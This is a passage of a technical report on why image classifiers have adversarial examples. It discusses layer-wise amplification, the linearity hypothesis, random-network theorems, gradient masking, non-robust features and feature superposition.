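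By the relative measure, the 2018 claim about nonlinearities is partly right. Suppose that the weighted sums of two units are (−10, 1) and a perturbation adds 0.5 to the second. Before ReLU, the change is about 5% of the vector's size. ReLU replaces the −10 with zero, so the same change of 0.5 is now 50% of what remains. ReLU can also shrink the relative change, as in the 100-pixel network, where it fell from 89% to 50%. And when ReLU zeroes a large coordinate that the perturbation didn't change, it also increases the relative size of harmless differences in the remaining coordinates.

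Relative change can also be misleading. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the representations of all images can share a large common part. Suppose every image has a representation close to (100, 100), and cats and dogs differ by 1. A change of 1 could then turn a cat into a dog, although it is less than 1% of the representation. It would be better to compare the change with the typical distance between classes, or with the change a harmless alteration causes. *A Few Large Shifts* makes the second comparison. It adjusts each layer's change for the number of units, computes the amplification from one layer to the next, and counts only growth beyond that of harmless transformations. The choice of measure affects how we should read the layer-by-layer measurements of trained networks later in this report.

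### Residual layers and normalisation

Most image classifiers since the mid-2010s contain residual layers, which compute x + g(x), where g is a short stack of ordinary layers. The difference between the two runs after such a layer is

δ + [ g(x + δ) − g(x) ].

The first term is the incoming change δ, passed on unchanged, and the second is whatever g adds to it. If g has a Lipschitz constant of K, the sum is at most (1 + K) times as large as δ. Scaman and Virmaux's general algorithm gives the same upper bound for a layer of this form. If K is below 1, the sum is also at least (1 − K) times as large as δ. A residual layer with small weights in g therefore passes every change on almost intact, whereas an ordinary layer with small weights shrinks every change.

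Each residual layer adds a term to the perturbation it receives, and how fast the perturbation grows over many layers depends on the directions of these terms. Suppose each of 50 layers adds a term 10% as large as the incoming perturbation. If every term points in the same direction as the perturbation, the perturbation grows by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. If every term is perpendicular to it, each layer multiplies its size by only √1.01, for a total growth factor of about 1.28. An attacker will look for perturbations that come closer to the first case.

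*Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026) models the accidental errors that arise when a computer stores numbers with limited precision. It assumes that hidden layers pass on a relative error without changing its size, so deeper networks suffer more because every layer adds errors of its own. It describes this growth as a power of the depth, which is far slower than exponential growth. The assumption may be reasonable for rounding errors, but it gives little reason to expect slow growth under an attack, because an attacker looks for the directions in which layers do amplify changes.

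Usually the weights enlarge a change, but normalisation can too. Batch normalisation, the most common kind in image classifiers, takes a unit's weighted sum for each image in a batch, subtracts the batch average and divides by the standard deviation. If the two images in a batch of two give sums of 1.00 and 1.02, the average is 1.01 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the results are −1 and +1, and the difference has grown from 0.02 to 2.

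Soleymani and Daneshmand (2026) prove in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that normalisation steps can make the Lipschitz constant grow exponentially with depth, even if every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1. Their result holds for linear activations, so the growth does not depend on ReLU. The normalisation is still nonlinear, because it divides by a number that depends on the data. Their theory also predicts that perturbations do more harm if they introduce directions that the input did not already contain. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, such perturbations reduced accuracy and margins much more than others at the same noise level.

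After training, image classifiers normally use stored averages and standard deviations for batch normalisation. This makes batch normalisation a fixed rescaling that we can merge into the weights, so the exponential growth in the theorem does not automatically apply to these networks.

### Switching, cancelling and bending

Besides adding a threshold, nonlinearity makes the sensitive directions depend on the input. A given perturbation changes a linear network's scores by the same amount for every image, but in a ReLU network the change depends on which units are active. A layer with m units has up to 2ᵐ patterns of active and inactive units, and each pattern has its own D and so its own linear map. In the 100-pixel network, a small step along u's weights doesn't change the scores of the original grey image. On the altered image, where u is active, a further step of 0.01 per pixel in the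 same direction raises score B by 4.

ReLU can also increase the amplification of a whole network, even though it never enlarges a distance itself. If two units receive x and −x and the next layer adds their outputs, the sum without ReLU is always zero, so changing x has no effect. ReLU stops the two contributions from cancelling, so the sum becomes |x| and a change in x passes through at full size. A ReLU network can therefore amplify a change more than the linear network with the same weights, as it does here, or less, as in the 100-pixel network, where ReLU halved the change in score B.

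The factor of 1/π in Scaman and Virmaux's calculation comes from the same effect. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so without ReLU, almost none of the first layer's strongest direction would line up with the second's. When the pattern of active units is favourable, ReLU removes the coordinates that would cancel the others, and about a third of the first layer's strongest direction lines up with the second's.

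Nonlinearity is best known for letting a network bend the boundaries between classes. If the scores are linear in the input, the boundary between two classes is flat, and one class can't lie on both sides of the other. If we use the two units above to set score A to |x|, and set score B to 1, the network returns B between −1 and 1 and A on either side. A second layer can bend the result again. If score A is the absolute value of |x| − 1 and score B is 0.5, the class changes at four points, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, although each hidden layer has only two units.

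Each added bend may bring a boundary close to some image. In the last example, no point between −1.5 and 1.5 is more than half a unit from a change of class, while the single boundary of a linear classifier on x could be much farther from most of those points. But bends also let a network route a boundary around the images and leave more room on both sides, which a flat boundary often can't do. The activation function allows either outcome, and the weights determine which occurs in a given network. Classifying photographs takes at least some bending, because linear classifiers do poorly on raw pixels even without an attack.

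## Is the cause nonlinearity, or too much linearity?

Papernot and McDaniel blamed the nonlinear steps between layers for adversarial examples. Four years earlier, Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. If that is right, the weights alone can make a small perturbation dangerous, and the activation functions matter mainly because they are too close to linear to stop it.

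### Many small changes in one weighted sum

Take a single weighted sum w·x of n pixel values. A perturbation η changes it by w·η. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the attacker gets the largest increase by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative:

η = ε · sign(w), so w·η = ε ( |w₁| + |w₂| + ⋯ + |wₙ| ) = ε m n,

where m is the average absolute weight. The limit ε stays the same however many pixels there are, but the shift grows with their number. The 100-pixel network relied on the same arithmetic.

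Changes of the same size but with random signs mostly cancel out. If the weights are all of similar size, such changes typically shift the sum by about ε m √n, so the attacker's changes shift it about √n times as far. That factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 388 for a 224 × 224-pixel colour photograph.

This applies to a deep network only if its scores are roughly linear near an image. Goodfellow and colleagues expected them to be, because designers make training easier by choosing components that behave linearly. ReLU is linear on each side of zero. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, but people tune sigmoid networks so that most units stay on its nearly straight middle part.

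Their main evidence was the success of FGSM, which should work badly on a network that is strongly nonlinear within the permitted range. It worked well on the networks they tried, including a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums.

| Model | Dataset | ε | Error on altered images | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier, no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
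| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

(The CIFAR-10 images had gone through preprocessing that changed their scale, so the 0.1 is not comparable with the limits on the 0–1 scale.)

They also moved one MNIST digit along the FGSM direction and plotted its ten class scores. The curves consisted of long straight pieces, and the wrong class kept the highest score over a wide range of ε. This doesn't fit the earlier comparison with rational numbers, which would make adversarial inputs isolated points. The problem also wasn't specific to individual networks. An attack on a combination of twelve maxout networks, each trained from different random starting weights, still caused a 91.1% error rate.

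Training on noisy images barely helped either. A maxout network trained with a random change of +ε or −ε at every pixel had an error rate of 86.2% on FGSM images, and one trained with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε had an error rate of 90.4%. We would expect this if noise cancels in the weighted sums, because the noise would then rarely produce a harmful perturbation during training.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a model that is far from linear, a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network. Each of its units responds strongly only near a stored point, and the unit's output falls towards zero in every direction away from that point. On MNIST, the network misclassified 55.4% of FGSM images, but its average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. They counted this as resistance, but by Petersen and Zech's definition, which considers only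 the predicted class, the network still failed on more than half of the images.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested why different models make the same mistakes. They made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier with no hidden layer and, for comparison, to the RBF network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the RBF and maxout networks, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that deep networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, though they accepted that this doesn't explain every shared mistake.

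"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" treats nonlinearity as a possible remedy and doesn't conclude that linear models are safer. A network with a hidden layer can keep its scores constant around every training image and still give different images different scores, which a linear classifier can't do. But such networks proved hard to train. Every network built for the paper with enough RBF-like behaviour to resist attack had a high error rate even on its own training images.

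### Linear classifiers that are hard to fool

The linear argument shows that the shift in the weighted sum w·x grows with the number of pixels, but it doesn't compare the shift with w·x itself. Tanay and Griffin (2016) pointed out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that w·x can also grow in proportion to the number of pixels, in which case the shift stays the same size relative to w·x.

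They tested this on the 3s and 7s of MNIST by enlarging the images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which gave about 51 times as many pixels. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a flat boundary with a wide gap on both sides, on each version. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with an l2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. In both cases, that is a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra dimensions gave the attacker no advantage.

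Whether high dimension helps the attacker depends on how the weights relate to the image. In an enlarged digit, each stroke covers more pixels and the SVM's weights follow the strokes, so the contributions to w·x keep adding up and the higher dimension need not help the attacker. If the weights were unrelated to the image, these contributions would mostly cancel. Their sum would then grow only in proportion to √n, and the attacker's shift would overtake it.

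Tanay and Griffin also built two classes of images that a linear classifier separates without any adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, a linear SVM had weights near zero on the left and near 1 on the right. Changing each pixel by ε therefore shifts the weighted sum by about 5,000ε, while the sums for a black and a white image differ by about 5,000. To reach the boundary, the attacker has to change each of the 5,000 pixels on the right by 0.5, a change with an l2 norm of about 35. The right half is then grey, and a person could no longer tell which class the image belongs to.

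Their other objection is about how the perturbations look. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet, a deep ImageNet classifier, on a photograph with an ε of 0.007, the value of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. The perturbation was invisible and resembled noise. For logistic regression on 3s and 7s, they used an ε of 0.25, which raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% but left plainly visible marks. They thought the pattern had no recognisable connection with 3s and 7s. Tanay and Griffin disagreed, because the weights look much like the average 3 minus the average 7. A classifier that misreads a 3 with a faint 7 drawn over it is therefore making a different kind of mistake from GoogLeNet.

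Their own explanation doesn't depend on nonlinearity either. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Because ordinary images hardly differ in those other directions, a classifier can tilt its boundary towards one of them without changing how it classifies these images. But an attacker can then push an image across the boundary by moving it a short distance in that direction.

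In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the data. But for a point at distance 1 along the high-variance direction, the distance to the boundary falls from 0.99 to 0.16. They also found that an SVM on MNIST had stronger adversarial examples when they weakened the regularisation, the part of training that discourages extreme weights. With strong regularisation, the SVM approached a classifier that picks the class with the nearer average image.

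Tanay and Griffin rejected the claim that linearity is enough to cause adversarial examples, but they agreed that a classifier with a flat boundary can have them.

### Does the network stay linear along the attack?

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested whether ReLU networks stay linear along an attack by counting the linear regions on the straight line between an image and its FGSM version. Earlier work had mostly sampled points, which can miss regions between the samples.

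The ExactLine method goes through the network one layer at a time. If a unit's weighted sum is −1 at one end of the line and 3 at the other, it reaches zero a quarter of the way along, so the method cuts the line there. It does this for every unit in the layer that switches on or off along the line. The layer is linear on each piece, so each piece is still straight when it reaches the next layer, where the method can cut it again. Following a single line takes much less computation than mapping all the regions around an image, because there may be exponentially many regions.

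The line crossed many regions even over the short distance to an FGSM image. Sotoudeh and Thakur divided the number of regions it crossed per unit of distance by the number for a random perturbation of the same size. In one set of normally trained networks, the median ratio was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. So for about three quarters of the lines, the network was less linear in the attack direction than in a random one, usually only somewhat.

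Sotoudeh and Thakur regarded this as a refutation of the linear explanation, because they took that explanation to require an image and its adversarial version to lie in the same region. Goodfellow and colleagues had made the weaker claim that networks are too linear to resist the attack. The line between the two images may cross hundreds of regions while the slope of the network's output along it stays nearly the same. Sotoudeh and Thakur recognized this too, and compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients in the regions along the line. They found an average difference of more than 250%.

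That is serious evidence against linearity near an image, but it doesn't show how close to linear the scores are along the attack direction. Suppose the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (1, 2.5). The difference is 250% of the original gradient, yet a step along the first coordinate has the same effect as before. An image has thousands of coordinates, so the gradient can change a lot in directions that the perturbation doesn't use. FGSM needs the slope along its own direction to persist, and its high success rate on ordinary networks suggests that it often does.

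Sotoudeh and Thakur tested networks with adversarial training against PGD and networks trained with DiffAI, a method for making networks provably robust. For the same change in input, these had up to five times fewer linear regions than normal networks. This result fits the linear explanation less well, because if too much linearity were the problem, we might expect training against attacks to make a network less linear. However, the robust networks may be flatter as well as straighter, and a linear function is dangerous only if it is steep compared with the margin. Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether having fewer regions contributes to robustness or merely accompanies it.

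Curvature measures how fast the slope changes, and its direction matters. For a smooth network, the margin after a perturbation δ is approximately

margin(x + δ) ≈ margin(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient of the margin and H, the Hessian, contains the rates at which the gradient changes. In a ReLU network H is zero inside each region, and the slope changes only at the borders between regions, but many small changes can add up to a similar bend.

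Suppose the margin is 1 and at first falls by 0.5 per unit of distance in the attack direction. If the slope stays constant, the attacker reaches the boundary at a distance of 2. If the rate of fall increases by 2 per unit of distance, the boundary is only about 0.78 away. If it decreases by 2 per unit instead, the margin never drops below about 0.94 and then rises again, so this direction doesn't lead to the boundary, although another might. Curvature can therefore make a network more or less vulnerable than we would predict from its gradient.

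The scores can also curve while the boundary stays flat. With two classes, for example, cubing the margin of a linear classifier makes the margin a curved function of the input but leaves the boundary flat and in the same place.

### Why random networks have adversarial examples

The linear explanation has its firmest mathematical support in networks with random weights, such as a network before training. Daniely and Shacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations*, started a series of theorems about them. Their result covered ReLU networks in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. For networks with one hidden layer, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, removed most of the restriction on width and showed that one gradient step is enough. Their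 network computes

f(x) = (1/√k) ( a₁ σ(w₁·x) + ⋯ + aₖ σ(wₖ·x) ),

and the sign of f(x) gives the class. It has k hidden units. Each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, and each of the d entries of wᵢ is a random number with variance 1/d. The input x has an l2 norm of √d.

With this scaling, each weighted sum wᵢ·x is typically about 1 in size. The signs aᵢ are random, so the units' contributions largely cancel, and the output is also about 1 in size. The gradient of f also has a length of about 1, so a step of length 1 along it should change the output by about 1 if the gradient doesn't change much on the way.

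Bubeck and colleagues proved that, for a smooth activation function, the Hessian has a norm of roughly 1/√d, where d is the number of values in the input. The gradient therefore stays nearly constant over distances much shorter than √d, and a step of constant length is enough to change the sign of the output. The input has a length of √d, so, ignoring the constants in the theorem, the step is about 1.8% of the input's length when d is 3,072 and about 0.26% when d is 150,528.

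ReLU complicates the proof because its slope jumps at zero. But a short step switches only a small share of the units on or off, and their contributions have random signs, so the total gradient hardly changes. For ReLU, the attacker can even use the sum of all the vectors aᵢwᵢ as the direction for every input. This agrees with Goodfellow and colleagues' view that a perturbation's direction matters more than the exact point it reaches. Bubeck and colleagues presented their theorems as confirmation of the linear hypothesis.

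Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to networks with any fixed number of layers. For any fixed input, a perturbation of relative size about 1/√d is very likely to change the sign of the output, though the constant multiplying 1/√d grows exponentially with depth. The narrowest layer up to a given point limits how many directions of change can reach that point, and their proof handles the groups of layers between these bottlenecks separately.

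Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed nearly any continuous, non-constant activation function. Their proof requires the network to be almost linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input. Sotoudeh and Thakur's region counts don't test this weaker condition.

A network of strongly nonlinear units can thus be nearly linear along the direction of the attack. The scale of the input still matters for some activation functions. Montanari and Wu give the example of a function that is zero up to 1 and rises above it. If the input is so small that every weighted sum lies far below 1, all the units output zero and a small perturbation has no effect.

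### Very deep random networks

The theorem for several layers needs a limit on depth. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random ReLU network with at least d³ layers, and widths in a suitable range, is nearly constant with probability at least 90%. Its output has the same sign for every input of a given length, so it has no adversarial examples but is also useless as a classifier.

We can follow this layer by layer through the angle θ between the representations of two inputs. In a wide random ReLU layer, the cosine of the new angle is about

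sin θ / π + (1 − θ/π) cos θ.

In a wide random ReLU network, two inputs at right angles are about 71 degrees apart after one layer, 60 after two and 53 after three. The angle keeps shrinking towards zero, until all inputs point in nearly the same direction. Without the ReLUs, each layer would roughly preserve the angle. So the nonlinearity in these networks makes different inputs more alike with depth, rather than gradually magnifying their differences.

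No real classifier comes near the depth in the theorem, d³, which is about 29 billion layers for CIFAR-10 images. Bartlett and colleagues did not know how the sensitivity changes between a small fixed depth and this one.

### From random weights to trained ones

According to the theorems, random networks are vulnerable because they combine a small output with a gradient as long as it would be if it were useful for classifying the input. The output is small because the weights have no particular relation to the input. Bartlett and colleagues start from the same observation about a linear function with random weights, whose value at x is usually far smaller than the length of its gradient times the length of x. Training, however, raises the margins on the training images and fits the weights to patterns in them, as in the SVM on enlarged digits, so a proof that depends on random weights no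 longer applies.

The proof for several layers also assumes a width that no real network has. The narrowest layer must be wider than a multiple of the logarithm of the largest width, raised to the power of 240 times the number of hidden layers. This condition probably reflects the method of proof more than a real threshold, since Bubeck and colleagues found experimental support for the same effect in random networks with several layers.

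In 2021, Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear and are vulnerable for that reason. Montanari and Wu describe a 2022 result for trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer, assuming that training ends with every training example correctly classified. These networks are not robust if they are trained on at most about √d examples, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 that would be around 55 images, far fewer than people normally use to train a classifier.

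The linear account falls short for networks trained on one-step adversarial examples. Bubeck and colleagues note that these networks can resist one-step attacks but still fail under attacks with several steps. If such a network were nearly linear over the whole range of permitted perturbations, extra steps would barely help the attacker.

Another argument doesn't depend on how the network computes its classes. Montanari and Wu summarise it for inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. If each of two classes covers a fixed share of the sphere, almost every point lies close to the boundary, whether the boundary is flat or intricate. They add that this explains why adversarial examples are so common, but not why a single gradient step finds them so easily. Photographs don't fill a sphere evenly, so it is unclear how far the argument applies to them.

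### Can stronger nonlinearity protect a network?

If networks are too linear, making them less linear should help them resist adversarial examples. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, tried this with saturation. A unit is saturated when it is on a flat part of its activation function, where a small change in its weighted sum barely changes its output. They took the idea from the branches of biological neurons, which often act like switches and add up only tens or hundreds of inputs linearly.

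During training, they added a penalty for every unit's distance from the flat part of its activation function. ReLU is flat below zero, so the penalty for a weighted sum t is max(t, 0), which pushes units to switch off. For the sigmoid, they used its slope, which is small near outputs of 0 and 1. They increased the penalty slowly so the networks could still learn.

On MNIST, a normally trained convolutional network had 5.62% accuracy under FGSM with an ε of 0.25. Adversarial training raised this to 83.83%, and the saturation penalty raised it to 98.45% without using any adversarial examples in training. Clean accuracy stayed above 99% in all three cases. The saturated sigmoid network also withstood many iterative attacks, including one that ran for 30 million steps.

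Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge gave a simpler explanation in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017). They trained their own fully connected networks with the penalty and examined the gradients. In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, and the rest were about sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in a normal network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged and the attack couldn't succeed.

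To get a usable gradient, they made the sigmoids less steep while computing it. They then gave the resulting image to the original saturated network. For the ReLU network, they scaled down the output layer instead.

| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Under plain FGSM | Under FGSM with stabilised gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sigmoid | 98% | 2.5% | – |
| Saturated sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
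| Normal ReLU | 98.7% | 0.2% | – |
| Saturated ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

The apparent robustness came from gradient masking. Brendel and Bethge didn't have the original code, so they couldn't be certain the same attack would break the original networks. But their own networks showed the same resistance to plain FGSM, and that resistance disappeared once the attack had a usable gradient.

A steep nonlinearity can hide the direction of the class boundary without moving it. Suppose a single unit computes sigmoid(1000 s), where s is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the class depends on whether the output is above 0.5. At s = 0.1 the output is so close to 1 that a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds it to exactly 1 and gets a slope of zero, which gives no information about where the boundary lies. The class still changes at s = 0, as it would with a multiplier of 1, and because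 s is linear, many small pixel changes can still add up to shift it.

Nayebi and Ganguli also described a protective effect that does not depend on saturation. Their networks had many weights near zero and a few very large ones. For a fixed l2 norm, a weight vector concentrated on a few pixels has a much smaller sum of absolute weights than one spread evenly over all of them. By the linear argument, a perturbation with an l-infinity limit can therefore change the weighted sum of the pixels less. With 10,000 weights, the sum of absolute weights can differ by a factor of up to 100.

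### What is left for nonlinearity to explain

FGSM fooled even a softmax classifier with no hidden layer, so nonlinearity is not necessary for adversarial examples. Linearity is not sufficient to cause them, since the linear SVM on half-black and half-white images had none despite its 10,000 input dimensions. That result depended on which patterns in the image the SVM weighted.

Szegedy and colleagues attacked linear and nonlinear classifiers on the same MNIST digits and needed nearly the same amount of distortion to fool each kind. Deep networks seem more fragile than linear ones if we compare the invisible change that fooled GoogLeNet with the visible marks that fooled a linear classifier on MNIST, but this gap may come from the images instead of the network. Tanay and Griffin argued that the number of pixels can't explain the gap, because their enlarged digits needed the same change per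 pixel as the small ones. Enlarging a digit adds no new detail, however, whereas a photograph has fine texture that a classifier can learn to use.

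## Why do trained layers respond to such small patterns?

A tiny change to an image can change its class because the change grows as it passes through the layers, but this doesn't explain why training leaves the network so sensitive in some directions. One answer is that faint patterns in photographs help to predict the class, so networks learn to respond to them. Another is that layers store more features than they have units, so the features overlap, and an attacker can exploit this.

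### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, use "feature" for any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0,

and it is also robust if it stays useful when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation for every input:

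average of [ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A non-robust feature in their sense meets the first condition and fails the second.

Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs using two measurements, broad shape and faint texture. Shape averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. Texture averages only +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, but its standard deviation is 0.05. If both are independent and normally distributed within each class, shape alone gets 84.1% of the animals right and texture alone gets 97.7%, because texture varies so little within a class. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average for cats divided by its variance, which gives 1 for shape and 40 for texture, and it gets 98.7% right. An average cat scores 1 + 4 = 5, and lowering its texture by just over 0.125 makes the classifier label it a dog. If the classifier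 used only shape, an attacker would have to lower the average cat's shape measurement by more than 1.

Ilyas and colleagues analysed a model of this type and found that adversarial training acts roughly as if the data varied more in every direction. Adding 0.1 to both variances in the example lowers the weight of shape from 1 to 0.91 and the weight of texture from 40 to about 1.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

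To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. For each training image, they chose a target class and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class. They then labeled the altered image with the target class, so a photograph of a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on the original test images with their correct labels.

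| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a simplified version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

The bottom row is the stronger evidence, although its figures are lower. If every altered dog has the label "cat", a network that learns the visible shape of a dog will call real dogs cats. Learning visible shapes therefore lowers the test accuracy, so the network can only have reached 43.7% by learning from the perturbations. With random targets, the visible shapes in the original images don't predict the labels, but the perturbation may add a little robust evidence for the target class. Gabriel Goh found that a network can get a small amount of test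 accuracy from this added evidence.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they took another image at random and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network gave both nearly the same representation in its last hidden layer. They gave the adjusted image the first image's label. Ordinary training on these adjusted images produced a network with good robust accuracy on the normal test set. When they used an ordinary network to adjust the images instead, the network trained on them was accurate on clean images but had almost no robustness. Changing only the training data can therefore make a network more robust.

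The feature account also explains why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, since both learn from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images. Adversarial examples made for a separate ResNet-50 more often fooled the designs that were more accurate on normal test images.

### What the experiment leaves open

Some adversarial examples don't seem to use features of the data. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but not others, and a network trained on them does not become a good classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of a particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may also have causes other than non-robust features.

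Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, proposed a stricter standard. They argued that if non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone, not just the labels of one task. They concluded that non-robust features do not meet this standard.

A classifier can also identify the label from a perturbation that contains nothing from the data. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studies the perturbations that one gradient step produces in random networks like those of Bubeck and colleagues. In these networks, the gradients of the output for all images point partly along one shared direction. To raise the loss, the attacker moves against the gradient for one class and along it for the other, so the perturbations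 for the two classes point opposite ways along the shared direction and a linear classifier can separate them perfectly.

Zhang and colleagues proved this for networks with one hidden layer, both before training and after training that barely moves the weights. Under more realistic conditions, including adversarially trained networks, a linear classifier could no longer separate the perturbations perfectly, but it still did much better on them than on the original images.

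Ilyas and colleagues' new networks scored well on ordinary photographs with no added noise, so at least some of the patterns the networks learned must occur in such photographs too. If the test images had been altered, the networks could have scored well just by detecting a code in the added noise.

Those patterns may or may not be real properties of cats and dogs. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, compares them to lens flares, which can help with prediction but are usually regarded by scientists as artefacts of the instrument. He argues that researchers need a theory of artefacts in deep learning before they can say which of the patterns are real properties of the things being classified.

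Some of the patterns may also be more familiar to people than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small, predictive parts of things people see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Buckner also describes experiments by Zhou and Firestone in which people saw images that look like nonsense and guessed which label a network had given each one. They did better than chance on most of the images.

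### Three features in two units

Researchers who study how a layer stores features in superposition treat each feature as a direction in the layer, and a representation as a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A layer with n units can have at most n perpendicular directions, so if it stores more than n features, some of their directions must overlap.

Suppose a layer of two units stores three features along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The next layer detects each feature by taking the dot product of the representation with that feature's direction, subtracting 0.8 and applying ReLU.

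| Strength of features 1, 2, 3 | Dot products | After subtracting 0.8 and applying ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0.71) | (0.2, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0.71) | (0, 0.2, 0) |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71, 1) | (0, 0, 0.2) |
| (1, 0.2, 0) | (1, 0.2, 0.85) | (0.2, 0, 0.05) |

In the first three rows, each feature occurs alone and only the correct detector switches on. The dot products of 0.71 with absent features are interference, and ReLU removes them because they are below 0.8. Without ReLU, the interference would reach later layers, and storing a third feature would be much less worthwhile.

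In the last row, an attacker has added 0.2 of feature 2 to an input that contains feature 1. This is too little to switch on the detector for feature 2. But it adds 0.14 of interference to the 0.71 that the detector for feature 3 already receives from feature 1, and the total switches that detector on even though the input doesn't contain feature 3. The same would happen if features 1 and 2 occurred together naturally, so the arrangement works well only for features that are usually absent.

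In a larger layer, the attacker can make smaller changes to more features. If 20 units store 100 features with evenly spread directions, each feature overlaps with the 99 others by about 0.2, some positively and some negatively. If a detector's threshold is 0.5, no other single feature can switch it on, even at full strength. But if the attacker changes each of the 99 by 0.03, in the direction that raises the target's dot product, the effects add up to about 0.59. This perturbation has an l2 norm of 0.3, whereas switching on the detector by adding the target feature itself would take 0.5.

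Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that the wrongly activated features can then interfere with others in the next layer. This is one way errors can build up with depth, as Papernot and McDaniel described. ReLU contributes indirectly by making it practical to store features in overlapping form.

### Tests in small networks

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features through a narrow layer and reconstruct it:

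h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The experiments in *Toy Models of Superposition* controlled superposition by varying how often each feature was absent, since the networks store more features when each is rarer. As superposition formed, vulnerability to adversarial perturbations rose more than threefold, and this vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per unit of the narrow layer. The paper leaves open how much of the problem in practice comes from superposition.

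Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 units. With the attack from the 2022 work, the correlation between features per unit and vulnerability was about 0.99. Training the networks on adversarial examples reduced both vulnerability and superposition. Other factors matter too. Vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict.

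Those networks reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses a classification task in which several input numbers give evidence for each class and the class with the largest total is correct, so the true class can be recomputed after every attack. When the narrow layer had as many units as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With two units, robust accuracy was 98.7% for two classes and 11.1% for eight. With five units, it was 92.0% for five classes and 33.5% for twenty.

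Most of these networks had no ReLU, and a version with ReLU behaved much the same. So interference can create adversarial examples even in a network whose scores are linear in its input.

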